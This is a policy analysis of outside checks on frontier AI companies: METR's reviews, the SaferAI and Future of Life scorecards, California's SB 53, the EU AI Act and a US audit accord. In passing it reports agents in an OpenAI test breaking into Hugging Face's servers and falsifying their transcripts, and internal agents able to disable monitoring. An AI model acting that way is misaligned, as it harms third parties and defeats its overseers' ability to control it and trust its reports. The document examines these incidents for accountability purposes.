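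The companies took part voluntarily, which could bias the results of such an exercise if participants could withdraw without public notice. If five companies joined and the one with the worst results left before publication, the average would improve and readers would have no way of knowing why. METR could guard against this in future rounds by publishing the list of participants at the start.

The pilot's results were also limited to a single month. METR published the report on May 19, nine weeks after that month ended.

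METR has also tested safeguards directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found weaknesses, but that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them. A reviewer with only a written report would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of the monitoring.

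### Who controls a review

The October review had stricter terms than Anthropic's policy allows for a full review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could remove any part of their text or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. The reviewers said they expected different terms in future.

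A company's power to veto reviews can mislead readers even about the reviews it allows to be published. If a company vetoed the harshest of every five reviews, the reviewer could still truthfully write in each of the other four that the company had removed nothing. The company could solve this problem by promising that the reviewer may always disclose a veto. In November, METR had a similar right to disclose redactions.

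METR's independence is also in dispute. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR is funded by donations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

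Anthropic's conflict rules address only part of this objection. They exclude reviewers who live with an Anthropic employee or are in a relationship with one, but not reviewers who are friends with employees, used to date one or share a building with them. The rules also don't address a reviewer's need for continued access. METR does not depend on Anthropic for its income, but it could not do this work without the company's cooperation.

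METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and within two months of Gyges's essay it criticized the misalignment report and disclosed that the public account understated acceleration. A captured reviewer could easily have avoided all three. But Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and METR's candor does not address those objections. Anthropic's policy does not require it to change a report when a reviewer finds the argument inadequate.

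## Outside scorecards of the frameworks

METR could judge Anthropic's reports because the company let it see unpublished evidence. Other outsiders grade developers from public documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, from the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and draws on wider evidence, including incidents and a survey. Neither group needs a company's permission, so no company can veto or redact the results.

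### Sixty-five criteria

The SaferAI team took its criteria from a method that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and continued testing. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

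Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one with decent information but important gaps gets 50. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, along with the passages it relied on, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact line it disputes.

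Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 35 percent for Anthropic. In a revised text from 2026, Anthropic scores 34 percent and the median is 18 percent. The team deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so the scores can't be read like school exam marks. It is more informative to compare them with the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers, which would be 54 percent. In governance, that company would score 75 percent against a median of 20 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their peers' provisions. It would score only 39 percent in risk analysis, where, for instance, no company gives a number for the greatest risk it is willing to impose on society.

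### How often to test

One criterion asks how often a company commits to testing its models. Anthropic scored 100 percent and Google DeepMind 10.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, the one the team graded, Anthropic had to reassess a model in depth after an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute" or once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Google DeepMind wrote that it "may run early warning evaluations more frequently" if its "safety buffer is no longer adequate", but did not give the buffer's size. Google DeepMind committed to a risk assessment when it first released a new frontier model, and to another if a later version had "meaningful new capabilities".

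Google DeepMind's rule makes some sense, since the public's exposure to a model rises sharply at release. The graders objected that a schedule should not depend on the company noticing a jump in ability, because by then the model may already be more capable than the company's safeguards can handle. Outsiders also cannot judge whether a test is late if the company decides which new capabilities are meaningful.

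Anthropic received a perfect score, while the South Korean company Naver scored 90 despite promising tests every three months. The graders checked whether a company had set a schedule in both time and computing power, and gave no extra credit for a shorter interval.

This criterion makes up 1.25 percent of the overall score under the study's weights. If Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's wording without running any more tests, it would gain about one point and roughly match Meta.

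### Does careful wording earn marks?

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately graded only the commitments in the frameworks, while other graders also consider research and model cards. Meta had committed more explicitly than Google DeepMind to modeling threats and to monitoring models after release.

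Length can also raise a score. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74 percent, after writing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote that it had "appropriate information security standards" and got 0. But detail on one subject has a limited effect on the overall score, and Amazon's was no better than the median.

A precise commitment can also be weak. xAI set a numerical limit for releasing a model, but the limit only requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK. This still helped xAI share the top score of 50 percent for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short.

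The graders answer most of these objections. They assessed only frameworks partly because counting research and model cards would have favored large companies, which publish far more of them. They mark down commitments worded with "may" because a framework is supposed to settle what a company will do before the danger arrives. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but the graders see that exposure as the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. On some criteria, they also give credit for outside audits in place of firm promises. They concede that they grade whether a commitment is present and cannot judge its quality.

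I find this persuasive about "may" but less so about the rankings. A one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind means very little when each criterion is scored in steps of up to 25 points and choosing between them takes a good deal of judgement. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. The team disclosed this, but drafting a policy with the graders' help gives a company an advantage in scoring, and its practice may not be any better. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The team suggests that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

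### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index on July 7, 2026. This edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

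The institute's staff collected the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts graded it. The panel included Stuart Russell, who coauthored the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the results and kept individual grades confidential. Readers can see all the evidence the panel saw, but they cannot trace a grade to a particular sentence, as they can with SaferAI's scores.

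Five companies appear on both scorecards:

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The agreement on the top ranks is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades. The frameworks also changed between the two assessments. SaferAI graded them as they stood in October 2025, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, while the panel had evidence up to June 3, 2026.

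The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Graders who work from documents can easily spot this kind of change because they only need the old and new texts.

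The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in one passage of the text. If four experts had graded each domain, raising two of the 24 grades by one step would have earned OpenAI a C+.

### Answering the survey, or not

In April the institute sent the companies 35 questions about things they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules, internal use of new models and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition, so the response rate fell slightly.

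OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model. It admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so outside testers could not have prevented any harm during that period.

A company that doesn't answer the survey also loses marks, because answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the experts weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, more than the 0.05 points by which xAI missed a D-. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That is a policy position, and a company could reject the call and still test its models carefully.

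Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the company told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

Mistral has a point, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. All four companies that NDTV lists as makers of open models finished in the bottom five. But open developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release and publish a safety framework as easily as other developers can, and the testing matters more when a release is irreversible.

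### Graded on paper

The index reflects companies' actual conduct more than SaferAI's study does. The experts considered lawsuits, incidents and the results of outside safety benchmarks. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, the institute says it cannot verify companies' individual claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

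OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because it tested for a broad range of dangers and worked with various outside testers. Four days after the index came out, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests gained access to Hugging Face's servers. The panel had graded the breadth of OpenAI's testing and had little published evidence about how securely the company ran the tests.

Graders can also overlook good practice. One expert wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", although METR had already published three reviews of the company's risk assessments. The expert may have been thinking only of the current flagship model, which none of those reviews covered.

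### Late and missing reports

Outsiders can much more easily check whether a company has published a promised report. They need only the promise and the dates of the model's release and the report. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that committed at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so. In the summer of 2026, the institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

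The best-known delays came in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card in April. It had labeled the first version experimental, and a company that does this can argue that the deadline hasn't arrived because the real release is still to come. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. It published a card in August.

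That same month, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version. In the draft, xAI wrote what it "would" do, but in the final version it wrote that it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results. The new wording would make it harder to call another missing card a broken promise. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, some of which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The company still tied for the top score, 75 percent, on SaferAI's criterion for public reporting of risks.

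In September 2025, Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. It dropped its example of "substantially accelerating" AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, and compared progress only with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note this change but still list the councils as a strength in their summary of the company. The new framework does not commit the company to publishing evaluation results, so outsiders who call a Google model card late are relying on custom or on promises made elsewhere. Laws in California and the European Union have since created firmer duties.

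A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, because it may have finished them and been slow to write them up. But until the report is published, people are using the model without knowing what the company found.

### How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI report now

For the 2026 index, the institute compared what each company had published about its flagship model by June 3.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the company's conclusions, but much of the detail on methods is in a separate report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Readers have to work out how far that report still applies. The company found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, an early warning, but not the critical level. It changed the model after the final round of tests and described the changes. The panel thought Google DeepMind's cards were slightly less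 detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta put its results for Muse Spark in a single report, with about 35 pages on biological, chemical and cyber risks. It rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. OpenAI had planned to publish a similar pair of ratings in 2023 and later dropped the plan. Meta ran its most sensitive tests without external tools, and says the results are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound is enough to support a rating of high risk, but it could not have shown that the model was safe.

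xAI covered the same subjects for Grok 4.1 in about two pages. It compared the model's benchmark scores with those of other models and, in some cases, people, but gave the model no risk rating. The company tested cyber abilities with only two benchmarks and provided no data on automated AI research. One of the experts called these omissions "gaping holes". Readers can see that Grok 4.1 performs much like its competitors, which is little comfort if the competitors are dangerous.

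All three companies' reports may have changed since. By July 21, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1, Grok 4.5 had come out under its developer's new name, SpaceXAI, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The index, which had graded GPT-5.5, was then two weeks old, and at least three of its nine companies had released newer models than the ones it had graded.

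## Disclosure required by law in California and the European Union

When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, the only disclosure rules it faced were those in its own framework. A California law, SB 53, now requires developers to publish a report with every new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document their testing for regulators, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The two laws differ most on outside checks. California requires none, while the EU expects some outside testing and lets the Commission examine models itself.

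### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller ones must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the act's penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

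A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's first policy.

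Each large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A developer must follow its published framework but can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If Larkfield, the invented developer, raised its threshold from 80 to 90 percent on March 1 and released a model the next day, it could wait until March 31 to publish the change.

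A large developer must also publish a report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The deadline depends on whether third parties can use the model, so calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would do little to justify a late report.

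A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

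- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 agents was not clearly reportable, although the law was written for such dangers. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the last kind of incident could plausibly apply. Some agents did falsify their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic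 risk.

The act also protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

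An earlier version of California's AI law protected any employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed this protection. An engineer outside the safety team can still use the state's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. That is likely to be the harder case in a field with few rules.

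Companies may redact their published documents without outside approval to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

### What a penalty changes

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

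These rules would have changed Larkfield's position, mainly through the rule on misleading statements. The attorney general would struggle to show that Larkfield had broken its own framework, because the framework let the chief executive decide what counted as an adequate test. But if Larkfield's staff knew that the model scored 86 percent with ten attempts and a search tool, the state could argue that publishing only the single-attempt score of 71 percent was misleading.

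If nobody at Larkfield had run the second test, the company could much more easily claim good faith. The law therefore punishes a company more readily for hiding a bad result than for not looking for one. A framework with specific rules on elicitation would close part of this gap, because skipping the second test would then be a violation. But such rules also give the state more grounds to fine the company, and SB 53 lets the company decide whether to write them.

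The first public accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Under SB 53, which was not in force a year earlier, this also meant accusing OpenAI of breaking the law, although the watchdog itself could not take the company to court.

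### Trust first, verify later

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent the attorney general a summary. Lawmakers removed the requirement before they passed the bill. In February 2026, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

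Without an audit, the attorney general has to learn about a violation from a whistleblower, a leak or the company itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state may therefore enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for the rules about testing, but the lack of an audit matters less for the rules about publishing, since anyone can see whether a report came out on time.

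*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, takes a more hopeful view of SB 53, as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

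The study describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen the supply of people and organizations able to evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also considers how much detail frameworks should contain, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports.

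In its first year, the law relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they reported. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives the office no power to test a model or inspect a company's logs. There is no official account of the year yet, because the office's first annual summary of incidents, anonymized and combined, is not due until January 1, 2027.

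Experts are also so scarce that the same people move between the regulator and the companies. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to their study has gone to OpenAI.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model.

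In November, after the summer's break-ins, a panel convened by Newsom proposed going much further, with mandatory independent auditors, a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Companies currently hire their own evaluators, and a METR employee told state senators that these evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

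Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would let the state see what a company had removed from its public report. None of these proposals is law, and the legislature returns on December 7.

### What the European Union requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times as high, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's stricter rules but not to SB 53. Under the EU rules, its developer must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, though developers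 have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The act says little about how to do any of this, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

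Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They send this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases they can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with the same exceptions as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

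The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to test each model, which SB 53 does not. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing could set demanding qualifications and let the call expire, though it would have to account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Even when outsiders do test the model, the company chooses them, so the rule does not guarantee an independent audit.

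The Code's incident rules cover more than California's. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach counts even if no one is killed or injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify much more easily, if the act applies to the testing that led to it.

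Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to check what companies tell it. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Grounds for a fine include refusing access to a model and giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a sum that would take hundreds of violations to reach under SB 53.

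### What only the regulator sees

Under both laws, regulators receive information that the public does not.

| Document | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; public summary if needed to manage systemic risk |
| Report on a new model | Public summary, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
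| Risk from internal use | Summary to the state only | No separate report |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the state only; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Reports to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California law gives the public a firmer right to some information about each new model than EU law does, but EU law gives its regulator, the AI Office, much more to read. The AI Office can routinely compare the full version of a developer's report with the public one, as METR did with Anthropic's August report, but the law does not require it to publish the comparison.

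California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. The exemption is reasonable because an incident report could describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. That justification is weaker once the developer has fixed it, but the exemption has no end date. Readers also cannot tell from an anonymized count which developer had the most incidents. If the state reported 12 incidents in 2026, one developer could have had all 12, or six could have had two each.

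### Voluntary policies and compliance frameworks

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says the company meets SB 53 and similar laws through "separate compliance frameworks". One reason it gives is that the policy and the law define catastrophic risk differently. The law's definition can cover an incident that seriously injures 51 people, while the policy is concerned with far larger dangers, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems.

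Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework makes voluntary commitments harder to enforce. If a company promises to publish a risk report every six months in its voluntary policy but not in its compliance framework, and then skips a report, the attorney general cannot fine it for departing from the framework. The state would have to argue that the company had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

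Policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework. thezvi quotes his complaint that the framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to thezvi's summary, Dario Amodei replied that the arrangement was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

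The case for flexibility has some merit, because if every published goal could lead to a fine, companies would publish fewer and easier goals, and Anthropic's log of ambitious targets might not exist. But internal use is one of the ten subjects SB 53 requires a framework to address, and the one outsiders can see least. A company could keep its voluntary policy separate from its binding one and still help readers by marking which promises appear in both.

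### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

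The suit relies on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that it accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second claim overlaps with SB 53's rule on false statements. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive.

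The remedies may help explain the choice. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also seeks fines, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts at $2,500 per violation. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents, and if each were one violation, the total would be $200,000. The state could ask for far more if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. A court order on testing would probably still matter more to OpenAI than any of these sums.

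OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes this. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with a subpoena had trouble getting the kind of evidence that METR's investigators read in six days at the company. A routine audit would not require a legal dispute to get that evidence.

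In the complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its statement that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may decide to disclose less, which is one of the better arguments for compulsory reporting. If every developer has to report the same kinds of incidents, staying silent is itself a violation, and the company that discloses is no longer the only one at legal risk.

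### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The argument is stronger for the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack than for any model already on the market when it was tested. If the exemption applies, the EU will have strong powers over models on the market but weak powers over the testing that caused this year's most serious incidents. California's SB 53 does cover internal use,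 but it gives the state few ways to check what a company reports about it.

### New York and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

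*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major bills that are before Congress or in draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that supporters would struggle to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override his veto.

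## The promised external auditors in the United States

President Trump opposes binding rules for AI, but on September 29, 2026, he signed a voluntary accord with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company promised to have an outsider assess its safety controls. On December 3 all six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Nobody has announced when the auditors must finish.

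### Four layers and five deadlines

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the "four layers of controls and audits" in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and try to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. The company will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. An independent committee of its board will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

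The accord had no dates until the December meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
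| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last commitment is the weakest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board review by that date.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has written its own internal standards for the controls the auditor will assess. If the auditor starts work in January, the board committee may meet to review compliance before the auditor has much to report.

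The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also sets no penalty and does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had signed, it could hire an auditor on December 31 to examine one control on one model, receive a critical report in 2028, show it only to the board and still meet every deadline.

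The administration has a task force on AI, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported in early October that nothing released so far gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force was created on October 4 and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is therefore due about February 1, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines.

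### What makes an examination an audit

An auditor, unlike an outside tester or reviewer, gives a formal opinion on whether a company meets a standard and can be held accountable if that opinion is careless. Financial auditing is the most familiar example.

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, and existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies without specifying how strict those policies must be. For now, an AI auditor would largely check whether a company had kept its own promises.

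A financial audit covers the whole company, so a business cannot submit only its healthiest subsidiary. AI developers have many models and systems, including internal tools and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. During the eleven months when Anthropic's contractors worked without biological filters, an auditor who tested only the public product could have found the filters working and given a correct but misleading opinion.

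Financial auditors can ask a bank how much money a company has instead of taking the company's word for it. If the company withholds evidence, they can qualify their opinion or refuse to give one, which investors notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat a company's unjustified refusal to provide evidence similarly, as grounds for assuming the worst. An evaluator whose contract lets the company block publication has no such leverage.

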